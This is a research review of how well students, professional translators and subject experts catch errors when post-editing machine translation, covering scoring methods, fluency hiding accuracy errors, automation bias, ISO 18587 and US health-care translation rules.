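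Students who work harder on a change of meaning may still correct it, and professionals may read smoothly past one because they missed it. Daems and colleagues recognise that they would need to compare the quality of the finished texts to know. They cite two earlier studies that bear more directly on what people correct. De Almeida and O'Brien (2010) found that more experienced translators post-edited faster and made more of the essential changes, but also made more changes that were only a matter of preference. Broekkamp and van den Bergh (1996) found that students revising a text with many grammatical errors switched their attention to grammar and ignored larger problems. Beginners may therefore overlook errors of meaning partly because they are busy with errors of form.

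### What changes during training

Professionals differ from students in age and much else besides training, so it is useful to follow the same people over time. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) followed students at the University of Szeged in Hungary. They began with good English but no experience of translation, and their course did not include specific training in post-editing. One group post-edited a translation of a 127-word text on bilingualism produced by DeepL, a neural system, and another translated the text from scratch. Of the 31 students who started, Lesznyák could compare results from the beginning and end of the course for only 13 post-editors and ten translators.

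| Average errors in the finished text | Post-editors, first year | Post-editors, second year | Translators, first year | Translators, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.19 | 6.46 | 10.65 | 8.30 |
| Fluency | 4.31 | 2.69 | 5.55 | 5.10 |
| Style | 5.96 | 5.58 | 5.80 | 5.85 |
| Terminology | 3.65 | 4.38 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Total | 21.12 | 19.12 | 25.40 | 23.15 |

Over the course, the post-editors' fluency errors fell by 38%, but their accuracy errors fell by only 10%, which could be due to chance. A teacher or client who read the finished texts without comparing them to the originals would have seen most of the improvement and few of the remaining problems. Among the students who translated from scratch, accuracy errors fell by 22% and fluency errors changed little, although Lesznyák could not rule out chance there either.

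The post-editors left 20% more terminology errors at the end of their training than at the beginning. Lesznyák offers two possible explanations. A colleague's analysis of the same students working on a legal text showed that they often relied on dubious online dictionaries or looked nothing up. Also, probably nobody had warned them that machine translation is weak on terminology, so they may not have known which terms to check.

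Lesznyák argues that the rise can't be dismissed as measurement error because it is statistically significant, but that is too confident for a sample of 13. She ran five tests on the post-editors, and the three significant results had p-values between 0.016 and 0.021. The simplest correction for five comparisons requires a p-value below 0.01, and none of the three is that low. The fall in fluency errors and the rise in terminology errors are both plausible but need confirmation from a larger group.

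The same caution applies to Lesznyák's statement that the post-editors improved more than the translators. When she compared the two groups' changes directly, she found no reliable difference, and the translators' average improvement was slightly larger (2.25 errors against 2.00). She also notes that the groups were so small that they may not have been balanced to begin with. Without a group of similar students who did not take the course, we can't be sure how much of the change was due to the training.

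These figures are for errors left in the finished text, so they also depend heavily on the quality of the machine's version. At the start of the course, the post-editors' texts had 7.19 accuracy errors on average, fewer than the 8.30 that trainees translating from scratch had at the end. Lesznyák concludes that good MT gives post-editors an advantage that human translators can hardly match. But complete beginners had that advantage before anyone had taught them to review, so much of it must have come from DeepL. An organisation that judged its reviewers by the quality of the final text could easily credit them for the machine's work.

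Lesznyák reports that some students could not decide whether the machine's wording was acceptable, and that these students tended to do worse. This more basic difficulty is different from inattention, and a translation course doesn't necessarily fix it. Finding one wording that works is a different task from judging whether someone else's wording is good enough, often without a better one in mind.

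### Different ways to score the same reviewer

Few studies count what students miss, and those that do may not count it in the same way. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022), in *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, set out seven possible scores and tried them on eleven master's students in Antwerp, who worked from Dutch into French, a foreign language for them. The three basic scores are:

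- lenient score = necessary corrections made
- strict score = necessary corrections made − new errors introduced
- detection score = necessary corrections made + failed attempts at a correction

Suppose a text has 20 errors, and a student fixes 12, tries to fix three more but gets them wrong, and introduces two new ones. The lenient score is 12 (60% of the original errors), the strict score is 10 (50%) and the detection score is 15 (75%). The remaining scores weight errors either by their effect on the reader or by what the students' course was supposed to teach. A teacher may give a grammar mistake a high weight because students should have learned to avoid it, even if it has little effect on the reader.

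For revising a human translation, Robert and colleagues found that the different scores gave significantly different results. For post-editing, the differences were not always significant, but with only eleven students, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. A statement that students catch 60% of errors therefore means little without the scoring rule. The detection score matters to somebody who has to approve a text mainly when the reviewer can pass a doubtful sentence to a colleague.

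Rankings of reviewers may be more stable than the rates themselves. Robert and colleagues describe a formula from 1983 by Arthern, who headed the English translation division at the Council of the European Communities and had to write reports on his staff:

S = X + F/2 + U/3

X is the number of errors of substance that the reviser left or introduced, F the number of errors of form, and U the number of unnecessary changes, so a lower score is better. Arthern later doubted that anyone could objectively separate substance from form, or necessary changes from unnecessary ones. In 1991 he dropped U and gave every remaining error the same weight. When he scored the same revisers again, the best four were the same people and the worst three were almost the same.

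## Does the reviewer need language skill or subject knowledge?

If the rise in terminology errors among the Szeged trainees holds up, it suggests that catching some errors requires subject knowledge, and that people from the field might catch them more reliably than people trained in translation. Minder and colleagues provide evidence on this by comparing language-technology researchers with a mixed group from translation and linguistics.

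Three neural systems (DeepL, Systran, and the European Commission's eTranslation) translated abstracts of language-technology papers from English into French. Sixteen researchers and a four-person translation group each corrected some of the translations. Thirteen of the researchers and three members of the translation group were native French speakers. Everyone was told to make each text clear and acceptable for a French-language journal, and not to use machine translation themselves. Nobody knew which system had produced a text.

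Both groups corrected the same 24 abstracts. Minder and colleagues then annotated these and scored each version for quality out of 100. The machine translations averaged 61.67, the researchers' versions 87.22 and the translation group's 77.91, so the researchers removed two thirds of the penalty points and the translation group 42%.

In the article, accurate corrections make up 53% of all annotated edits for the researchers and 45% for the translation group, but those edits include changes to text that was already correct. The gap is wider when only the machine's errors are counted.

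| What happened to the machine's errors | Researchers | Translation group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Total errors in the machine's text | 353 | 358 |
| New errors added by the reviewer | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

The translation group left almost twice as many errors untouched as the researchers. The researchers added slightly more errors, but this only slightly reduced their advantage. Both groups started from the same machine translations, but the error totals for those translations differ by five, presumably because the annotators sometimes divided the same faulty passage into different numbers of errors.

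Minder and colleagues also ran COMET, a neural network that scores translations automatically, on the full set of 337 corrected texts. The scores rose by less than one point for each group. A manager choosing reviewers by these scores would have seen almost no difference between the groups and almost no benefit from review.

### What each group noticed

The researchers' advantage is clearest in terminology. The machine translations had from 4.5 terminology errors per abstract (DeepL) to 8.1 (eTranslation), compared with 1.6 in the researchers' versions and 2.6 in the translation group's. The translation group seems to have known that terms were the weak point, because its members rated terminology problems as more serious than problems of grammar, style or faithfulness. But a reviewer who suspects that a term is wrong still has to know or find the right one.

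Only about 23 of the 59 extra errors in the translation group's texts were in terms. Many of the others were in complex noun phrases, where the group made errors most often. English can string nouns and adjectives together without showing how they relate, while French usually has to make the relation explicit. For example, "low-resource language models" could mean models for languages in which little text exists, or language models that themselves have few resources. Somebody in the field knows that the first is the usual meaning, but both give grammatical French, so a translator from outside the field may accept whichever one the machine produced. Subject knowledge therefore also helps with errors that look like matters of grammar.

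The researchers had different weaknesses. Awkward style and omissions were the second and third most frequent errors in their texts. Omission was not among the ten most frequent errors in the translation group's texts, or in the output of any of the three systems, so the researchers probably introduced many of the omissions themselves. They also rewrote more freely, and their versions averaged 196 words, compared with 177 for the translation group and 175 for the machine output.

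Minder and colleagues conclude that the researchers' texts were better in language and terminology, while the translation group's were more faithful to the content of the source. The claim about faithfulness is less secure because it appears to rest on how each group's remaining errors divide into categories. The researchers had far fewer errors overall, so they would have more content errors than the translation group only if such errors made up a share more than about 1.45 times as large. The high rank of omissions is better evidence that the researchers were less careful about including everything in the source.

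### Other explanations for the gap

The researchers may have done better for reasons that have little to do with knowing the field. Minder and colleagues encouraged them to correct translations of their own papers. An author remembers what the abstract was supposed to say and has a personal interest in getting it right, so another specialist in the same field would probably catch fewer errors. Some of the researchers' content errors may also be deliberate changes. If an author cuts a phrase because it seems superfluous, an annotator who compares the French with the English will still mark it as an omission.

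The workloads also differed. The four people in the translation group corrected 242 texts, about 60 each, while the sixteen researchers corrected 95, about six each. Someone on their fortieth abstract outside their own field may well read less closely than an author checking a handful.

Translators also learn to make only necessary changes when they post-edit. Across all the texts, the researchers made roughly twice as many edits per hundred words as the translation group. Minder and colleagues consider both restraint and lack of specialised knowledge as explanations. Restraint may explain some of the difference in editing, but it does not explain why serious errors survived. If it were the main reason, most of the errors the translation group left should have been trivial. But their texts had more errors that lost points, while the researchers' texts had more neutral errors, which lost no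 points.

The translation group had only four people, so one weak reviewer could have lowered its results considerably. All the critical errors in the corrected texts came from a single text by one member of that group. Each critical error carries a 25-point penalty, which takes about 17 points off the quality score of a 150-word abstract. If all 24 abstracts had equal weight, that would lower the average by 0.7 points. The text would need about thirteen critical errors to produce the whole gap of 9.3 points. That many is unlikely, so this text probably explains only part of the gap. But the same person may also have left many lesser errors in other abstracts, and four other translators could have produced a noticeably different result.

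Another comparison favours the subject-knowledge explanation. eTranslation's output was the worst of the three, yet the researchers' corrected versions of it were about as good as their other texts, while the translation group's scored fairly low. The researchers may have used their own knowledge to work out what a muddled sentence should say, while the translation group depended more on the machine's wording. The result could also arise because the researchers were correcting their own abstracts and hardly needed the machine's version.

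Both groups in the experiment could read English and write French, so it did not compare language skill with subject knowledge in general. The researchers lacked translation training, which is a much smaller handicap than lacking a language. The result suggests that, among people who know both languages, familiarity with the subject may matter more than training in translation. It does not cover subject experts who know only one of the languages.

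### An expert who could not read the source

In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (2014), Schwartz studied a subject expert who corrected machine translations without knowing the source language. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had asked eight people to correct English translations of a large set of Russian texts, also without the source language. A judge found 57% of the sentences correct when the text was originally Russian, and 71% when it had been written in English and translated into Russian. Schwartz suspected that reviewers who knew the subject would do better.

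He tested this with a French research article about machine-translating a literary work. The reviewer was a native English speaker who knew the field but not French. For each of the article's 241 segments, which included headings, footnotes and table entries as well as sentences, the reviewer saw the output of three MT systems and could combine them freely. The reviewer marked each segment as "confident", as needing verification, or as partly or completely unsure. A bilingual post-editor handled every segment not marked "confident".

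The reviewer, who knew no French, was confident about 209 of the 241 segments (87%). A separate bilingual judge checked all 241 against the French and found 202 of those 209 completely correct. The reviewer had therefore translated 84% of the article correctly and was wrong about only 3% of the segments they were confident in. The reviewer also edited substantially. Even Google Translate's version, the closest of the three to the finished text, differed from it by about 35 word changes per hundred words.

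Four of the seven flawed segments had only minor faults, one of them apparently just a stray space in a web address. The others show more clearly that subject knowledge helps a reviewer reject statements that are unlikely to be true, but is much less useful for telling which of two true statements the author made. For example, according to the French article, current techniques make it possible to produce translations of ever-rising quality. The reviewer's version was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." This reads perfectly and an expert would agree with it, which is probably why the reviewer saw no reason to doubt it.

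Some of the other mistakes were visible in the English alone, but the reviewer, an expert and native speaker, still missed them. The reviewer was confident about a sentence saying that a questionnaire began with questions to "better understand the profile of the player", although the same sentence went on to discuss readers. The French word *lecteur* can mean either a reader or a device such as a disc player. Another segment, "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully the content of the article by Powers", is barely grammatical, and the judge scored it as the only one of the seven with a serious loss of meaning.

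Schwartz recommends this arrangement as a form of triage, in which the expert handles most of the text and passes difficult sentences to a bilingual colleague. The judge estimated that correcting the remaining faulty segments would take about fifteen minutes, but this excludes the time needed to find them. The seven errors were in segments that the expert considered safe, so a bilingual reader had to read the whole article to find them. Triage avoids this full reading only if the client can accept such errors.

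The success rate also depends on favourable conditions. French and English share a great deal of vocabulary and word order, and when one of the three translations of a sentence lacks a clause or contains a strange word, another may supply what is needed. The study had only one reviewer and one document, as Schwartz acknowledges, and no reviewer from outside the field corrected the same article for comparison. Nor did anyone judge the machine translations before editing, so we cannot calculate a correction rate or tell how many of the 202 good segments were already right. The study shows that a subject expert can sometimes do very well without the source language, but not how much of that success came from the expertise.

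### Requirements in standards and law

ISO's standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, does not choose between language skill and subject knowledge. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, lists the six competences it requires:

- translation
- language and writing in the relevant text types
- research and finding information
- knowledge of the cultures involved
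- technical skill
- knowledge of the subject

Post-editors must meet the same requirements as people who translate without a machine, and they also need a general knowledge of machine translation and a basic understanding of its common errors. Yamada doubts that this understanding is easy to acquire, because different systems make different errors and the technology changes too quickly for anyone to predict them.

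Neither group in the French experiment was fully qualified by this list, since each lacked at least one of the six requirements. The research requirement matters because a translator who can find the accepted term in specialist publications has less need to know it in advance. But research helps less when an error doesn't look wrong. For example, a translator who takes "low-resource" to describe the models has no particular reason to look it up.

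The standard is voluntary, but translation companies can be certified under it. Crossley's *ISO 18587* describes a revision that began in October 2023 and was due for publication in October 2026. The revision puts more emphasis on restricting the work to qualified post-editors and adds guidance for deciding whether a text is suitable for machine translation and post-editing. The committee also wanted to include generative AI. *Translation services* (2026), the entry for the draft from the German standards body DIN, gives the scope as post-editing "non-human translation output", which still includes post-editors' competences.

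American health law contains a more specific requirement. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its regulations include rules on language. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the regulation as of 20 July 2026, gives three circumstances in which a health provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result:

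- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Any one of these is enough. Consent forms and instructions for taking medicine would normally meet at least one of the conditions.

The requirement for human review still applies, although a court case has cast some doubt on the regulation as a whole. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those provisions but would continue to enforce the others, including the ban on national-origin discrimination, which is the legal basis for the language rules.

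HHS has held this position for some time. The trade news site Slator reported that, in explaining an earlier version of the regulations, HHS accepted automated translation as a provider's only tool if a qualified translator checked the result for accuracy and edited it as needed. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that, for the later proposal, HHS acknowledged that the technology had become more accurate but pointed to the possible consequences of a mistake and to studies that had found unacceptable error rates. MT has improved since then, but the review requirement depends on the kind of text, not on how often the system is wrong.

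The law favours language skill over subject knowledge. Under the regulation's definitions, a qualified translator must be able to handle any specialised vocabulary the text requires, but nobody with medical training has to see the translation. This seems to conflict with the evidence from the French abstracts, where the translation group's trouble was with technical language.

Relying on a hospital's subject expert is usually worse, however, because the expert tends not to know the other language. A physician who has written discharge instructions in English knows exactly what they should say but may be unable to read the Vietnamese version. Without further aid from the hospital, such a physician cannot notice even an obvious error in it. Schwartz's good results do not carry over to this situation, because Schwartz's reviewer could not read the source but could judge the English translation.

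A bilingual nurse or doctor resembles the researchers who corrected French abstracts, and might well fix more errors than a translator with no medical background. The regulation allows qualified bilingual staff to communicate with patients directly, but only a qualified translator may carry out the required review of a machine translation. The researchers tended to leave things out, which partly justifies the restriction. An omission that may do no harm in an abstract may hurt patients if it removes a warning from their instructions.

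Using both kinds of reviewer would be safer if they miss different errors. In the French experiment, 28% of the machine's errors remained after the researchers' review and 46% after the translation group's. If the two groups' misses were unrelated, only about 13% would escape both. If the translation group missed every error that the researchers missed, adding its review would remove none of the remaining errors. It would still make sense for the translator to go last, because a translator who compares the text with the source can also restore what the expert left out. Both groups corrected the same 24 translations, so comparing the annotated texts could show how far their misses overlapped.

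## Does more fluent machine output hide its errors better?

How many errors a reviewer misses depends on the text as well as the reviewer's skills. Smoother neural output contains fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Yamada tested this by giving two groups of Japanese students the same English text with machine translations from 2014 and 2017.

Both experiments used a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. In the first, 43 students from two universities corrected a Japanese translation by Google's statistical system. After Google introduced neural translation in 2016, Yamada repeated the experiment with 28 students at Kansai University, using the new system's translation. Both groups averaged about 800 out of 990 on the TOEIC, a test of workplace English, so their English was somewhat limited. They also had little practice in post-editing, which took up only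 two or three of the fifteen sessions in their practical translation course.

| | Statistical output, 2014 | Neural output, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine's text | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the machine's text | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Correction rate for major errors | 77.7% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest rate for one student | 41% and 93% | 40% and 90% |
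| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The correction rate fell by almost ten percentage points, but the finished texts were better. The first term in the formula for errors left, E(1 − c) + I, was 31 × (1 − 0.777) = 6.9 for the statistical output and 10 × (1 − 0.68) = 3.2 for the neural output. The neural output had only ten errors to start with, so students would have left as many as the 2014 group only if they had corrected fewer than a third of them. Yamada's figures cover only errors that came from the machine, so both results omit I, the number of errors that students added.

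Yamada is inconsistent about whether the correction rate really fell. In the abstract he writes that students had a poorer rate with neural output. In the conclusion he writes that the rate did not differ significantly, then tries to explain why it was poorer. He gives statistical tests for the students' effort and the amount they edited, but none for the correction rate.

The small number of errors is a bigger problem than the missing test. The neural version had only ten major errors, so one error that every student missed would lower the rate by ten percentage points, about the size of the whole drop. Testing more students on the same passage would not solve this. Yamada recommends using several source texts in future studies.

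### Not noticing an error and not knowing the answer

More than half of the errors that students left in the neural version were in two of its 26 segments, with 38% in the worst one. In the English, Apple had failed to deliver an operating system called Copland, and "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". Amelio, who ran Apple, was looking for a replacement system. In the Japanese version, he moved to NeXT Computer, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese sentence reads naturally and describes something executives often do.

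Students edited this segment less than the average one (0.150 against 0.210, on a scale where 0 means no change). Yamada concludes that most of them overlooked the wrong verb. The segment was long and contained other errors, so this verb does not account for the whole 38%.

The other segment had 14% of the remaining errors. In the English, Jobs "was credited in Toy Story (1995) as an executive producer", but in the machine translation he "became a member" as an executive producer. Students changed this segment more than average (0.245). Some of them wrote that Jobs had invested money, which is also wrong, although he did invest in the company behind the film. Like the editors who worked without the source, they had used background knowledge to replace an odd statement with a believable one.

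Yamada first writes that few students detected this error, but later writes that most were aware of it and revised it incorrectly. The later account fits the amount of editing better. But editing was measured across the whole segment, so some students may have rewritten other words and left the verb unchanged.

Yamada relates both errors to a classification from an earlier study, in which he and his colleagues interviewed students about why they had mistranslated. Some students had paid no attention to the problem, either through carelessness or because they had learned the wrong meaning of a word. Others had paid attention but found no good solution, acted on a wrong assumption, or understood the source but failed to express it.

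A student who believes that "turn to" means "move to" can compare the two texts carefully and still conclude that they agree, so telling the student to concentrate will not help. Students who stumbled over "credited" knew or suspected that something was wrong and could have asked somebody with better English. The error with "turned to" is more dangerous for anyone relying on the review, because the reviewer has no reason to ask for help.

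### Hidden errors or harder ones

The lower correction rate has two plausible explanations. Smooth wording may cause reviewers to overlook errors they would have noticed in clumsier text. Alternatively, the newer system may have removed mostly errors that were easy to catch, which could lower the students' average even if they were just as good as before at catching any particular error.

An invented example shows how large the effect of removing easy errors could be. Suppose students correct 95% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones, whichever system made them. In a text with 21 easy errors and 10 hard ones, they correct 77% overall. If a better system removes 16 of the easy errors and 5 of the hard ones, they correct 67.5%, although they are just as alert as before. These rates are close to Yamada's.

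Yamada's results give some support to this explanation. The same two segments were the worst in both experiments. If the difficulty depended mainly on how fluent each system's output was, the worst segments would probably have differed. Yamada attributes both errors to the students' limited English and says this cause is not specific to post-editing.

The types of error also changed. The statistical version had many untranslated words, over-literal phrases and syntax errors, which students can easily spot. The main problem in the neural version was distorted meaning, which was also the students' main problem when they translated a text from scratch (42% of their errors). Yamada argues that the statistical system and the students compensated for each other's weaknesses, while the neural system tends to fail where students do.

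The students' effort ratings support the same conclusion. They rated post-editing at 75% of the effort of ordinary translation with the statistical output and 79% with the neural output, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The neural group reported this similar effort even though it made fewer changes. If those students had just missed hidden errors, the work should have felt easier. Yamada infers that they spent their effort on a few difficult corrections.

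But the neural system resolved the problems in two other segments that had given the 2014 group a lot of trouble. Yamada also does not print the statistical translations of the two worst segments, so readers cannot check whether both groups of students faced the same errors in those sentences. The explanations also overlap, since natural wording was probably part of what made "moved to" hard to spot. To separate them, an experimenter could plant the same mistranslation in a smooth and a clumsy version of one sentence and compare the correction rates.

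### Which errors survive editing

Some errors are much easier to correct than others, as the easy-errors explanation assumes. In *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, Comparin and Mendes (2017) studied Unbabel, a company that sends machine translations to an online community of editors. An annotator marked the errors in Google's Italian translations of English travel descriptions and customer-service emails, then marked the errors in the edited text after the first round of editing.

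| Type of error | Before editing | After editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Word order | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Wrong choice of word | 165 | 37 | 78% |
| Untranslated words | 27 | 9 | 67% |
| Names | 19 | 15 | 21% |
| All fluency errors | 848 | 83 | 90% |
| All accuracy errors | 236 | 55 | 77% |
| All errors | 1,104 | 170 | 85% |

Editing made the text much better, but the share of errors that were accuracy errors rose from 21% before editing to 32% after. A better system could lower the overall share of errors that editors remove, even if they corrected each kind as successfully as before. If the system had made a tenth as many fluency errors and just as many accuracy errors, editors would have removed 80% of the two kinds combined instead of 87%.

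Comparin and Mendes compared error totals and did not follow each error, so the reductions are not strictly correction rates. The second count includes any mistakes that editors added. The annotation tool also allowed only one error per expression, so a lesser error could go uncounted until an editor removed a more serious one. This is probably why terminology errors rose from 0 to 14.

The students' 68% for major errors is not obviously far below professional work. Yamada judges that they fell short of the 85% he treats as the standard for professionals, but that figure comes from one company's online editors in a first round, on errors of every size. The European Commission's translators corrected 74% of mistranslations in their experiment, though their texts and tasks differed from the students'.

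A small Spanish study illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a translation has fewer errors or just hides them better. Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia (2021), in *What Do Post-Editors Correct?*, trained a statistical and a neural system on the same data and used both to translate 791 words of an English paper about a cancer treatment. Two professional translators corrected each version. They made an average of 149 corrections to the statistical output and 141 to the neural output, not a reliable difference. But they corrected fewer mistranslations in the neural output, an average of 18.5 compared with 29. The editors of the neural version also corrected only 5 or 6 critical errors each, compared with 11 or 13 for the editors of the statistical version.

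Álvarez-Vidal and his co-authors conclude that the neural system conveyed the meaning better. They are probably right, but they counted only what the editors changed, so a critical error that both editors missed would have been treated as a correct translation. The two editors of the statistical version corrected 24 and 34 mistranslations in the same text, so if all 34 were real errors, the other editor missed at least ten.

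The editors made about 54 fluency corrections to each version, so the neural output was not noticeably smoother in this case. It needed about twice as many corrections of medical terms as the other version (30.5 against 15 on average), although one term that recurs throughout a text can inflate the count.

### How readers react to fluent mistakes

Studies of readers test the effect of fluent wording more directly. In *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), 63 professional translators rated neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. They first saw only the English and rated its fluency and how likely it was to match the meaning of the original. They then saw the source and rated the translation's accuracy.

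Believability and fluency had a correlation of 0.94. Of the segments with above-average fluency, 93% were also above average in believability, compared with 10% of the less fluent ones. In one talk, a film-maker who had lost his negatives in a fire explained that "Sputnik" was downtown and had survived. One system wrote "'Putnik' was an interactive film", which is wrong but believable. Another version began "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city", which would not mislead anyone.

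About 22% of the inaccurate translations were believable. The share was highest for Arabic (26%), where the system had the most training data and the best automatic score, as one would expect if better systems make more convincing mistakes. But it was higher for Korean (22%), the weakest of the three, than for Farsi (19%), so it did not rise steadily with system quality. Martindale and colleagues also mention a case in which Israeli police, without consulting an Arabic speaker, arrested a man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

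Readers may continue to trust a system even after seeing a correct translation that contradicts its output. *Fluency Over Adequacy* reports an experiment in which 89 people in the United States read five machine translations of news passages and saw a human translation after each one. For the fourth passage, some got a good translation, some a clumsy one and some a misleading one, which was fluent but had the wrong meaning. The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not reliably different from the change in the control group. Readers' trust in the misleading translation itself was 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

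This experiment used a single misleading passage, and only 28 people read it. They had nothing at stake, and nobody checked whether they had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised the machine translation had misled them.

The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues did give people feedback. Visitors used a translated message to choose between two pictures and were then told whether they were right. One Spanish message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, and the correct picture showed a decorated floor. The English translation began "Write letters and signs", which fitted a picture of handwritten notes. Errors of this kind led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but did not make them less confident.

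At the end, visitors who had encountered such misleading errors were less willing to use the system again than those whose accuracy errors had done no harm (2.90 versus 3.00 on a five-point scale). This small difference suggests that people can lose trust in fluent translations when they experience the consequences of errors. But visitors who had seen only harmless fluency errors were no more willing to use the system again than those who had been misled (2.81). People who approve documents often never learn of the consequences, or learn of them long after the decision.

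### Professional and untrained raters

People without translation training also tend to give neural output higher marks than professionals do. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate human translations and output from leading 2020 systems on the same 0-to-6 scale.

| Average rating | Crowd workers | Professionals |
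|---|---|---|
| English–German, best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English–German, best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese–English, best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese–English, best machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |

The crowd workers rated the best human and machine translations almost the same, and for Chinese they put a machine first. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. For German, the two groups gave the best human translation similar marks, so the crowd workers were not simply more generous. They seem to have missed faults in the machine translations that the professionals noticed.

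The crowd workers also undervalued one good translation. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing German translation as freely as possible. The professionals rated it above all the machine translations, but the crowd workers rated two systems higher. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in the same translations. Accuracy errors made up roughly four fifths of the major errors in both language pairs, while fluency errors made up about 5% to 7%. A rater who judges these translations mainly by how well they read will therefore miss most of the major errors.

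A person who rates a sentence five out of six might still correct it if asked, but earlier research suggests that crowd workers often don't. According to *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), crowd workers in a project covering eleven languages rated machine translations higher for both fluency and accuracy than professionals did, and did very little post-editing.

### Output from language models

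Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured how many errors different people find in 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 WMT evaluations, including output from newer language models. Three professional linguists marked errors in each translation. The researchers used two of the linguists as the standard and calculated what share of the errors they marked were also marked by other people. The untrained people were native Russian speakers with advanced English.

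| Who marked the errors | Share of all errors found | Share of severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| The third professional | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Untrained people, seeing two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Untrained people, seeing one translation | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| Standard WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The professional also saw two translations together, so the fair comparison is with the untrained people who did the same. They found about 85% as many severe errors as the professional, a smaller gap than the 2020 crowd ratings would suggest. When untrained people saw only one translation, as most people do when they approve a text, they found half of the severe errors. The professionals confirmed a slightly larger share of the untrained people's marks than of the third professional's, so a larger proportion of false alarms did not accompany the missed errors.

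The low percentages partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. The third professional's marks matched a colleague's less than half the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports agreement well below 0.667 on a standard scale, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The figures for severe errors are more useful because professionals agree on those errors more often.

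These percentages are not directly comparable with Yamada's correction rates, because the annotators had to mark errors but not fix them, and they worked on different texts in another language. To find out whether people overlook more errors in a language model's output than in older output, researchers would need similar reviewers to check both versions of the same text.

Many of the errors people missed were detectable. The researchers' automatic checker, which combines the judgements of three language models, found 82% of the severe errors, compared with 65% for the third professional.

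## Does seeing the machine's version first change what people write?

In *The impact of machine translation on the translation quality of undergraduate translation*, Zhang and Qian (2023) had ten undergraduates in China correct a machine translation of an English text that mentioned "English speakers with no other language". The machine's Chinese version meant only "English users", and seven of the ten kept it. Reviewers may leave a detectable error like this in place for several reasons.

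Some of the seven may not have noticed that half the phrase was missing, which could just as well happen with a human translation. Others may have looked for a better phrase but thought of nothing else because "English users" was already in front of them. This would be priming, in which wording people have already seen influences the wording they then produce or accept. A student may also have noticed the gap but decided that the machine was probably right. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it.

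All these students would hand in the same error, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right by counting errors. To detect priming, they need a second group who translate the passage without seeing the machine's version. If post-editors use the machine's wording more often than this group does, even where several wordings are correct, seeing it has influenced them. Automation bias depends on what reviewers believe about the text, so researchers can test for it by showing everyone the same translation and telling half of them that a person wrote it. Plain misses should be equally common under either label, and a reviewer with the necessary knowledge should be able to correct one once someone points to it.

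Daems and Macken (2020) switched the labels on machine and human translations given to professional translators. According to Li and Daems (2025), the translators changed the machine translation most, and improved it most, when they thought a person had written it. Automation bias could explain this, but so could professional custom, because post-editors learn to keep as much of the machine's text as they can.

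Li and Daems asked sixteen master's students to guess whether a translation came from a person or a machine, and then to revise it. The quality of the revision varied with the type of text and with what the students believed. But the students formed these beliefs themselves, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. A student who was already reading carefully may have spotted a strange error and concluded that a machine wrote the text.

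### Errors that recur after post-editing

Before their eye-tracking experiment, Vardaro and colleagues studied real translation work from the European Commission's files. They collected 902 machine-translated segments from 24 English texts and followed each one from the machine's German through post-editing to a second translator's revision. They counted whatever the post-editor changed as an error in the machine's version, and whatever the second translator changed as an error in the post-edited version.

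| Kind of error | In the machine's version | In the post-edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 1,962 | 398 |
| Function words | 655 | 98 |
| Mistranslations and wrong terms | 630 | 54 |

Vardaro and colleagues then tested whether sentences with more errors of one kind in the machine's version still had more of them after post-editing. Each mistranslation or terminology error in the machine's sentence was associated with 0.03 more such errors in the post-edited sentence, and each style error with 0.05 more. They found no reliable relationship for function words. They conclude that the machine's output primed the post-editors to some extent, so that they sometimes failed to find the right solution and the reviser had to correct the same type of error again.

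These effects are very small. At 0.03 per error, the post-edited sentence would have one more mistranslation on average for about every 33 more in the machine's sentence. At that rate, the machine's 630 mistranslations and wrong terms would account for about 19 of the 54 that the revisers corrected. If the analysis covered all 902 segments, the published statistics imply that the number of errors in the machine's sentence explains about 0.6% of the variation in the number in the post-edited sentence, for both kinds of error.

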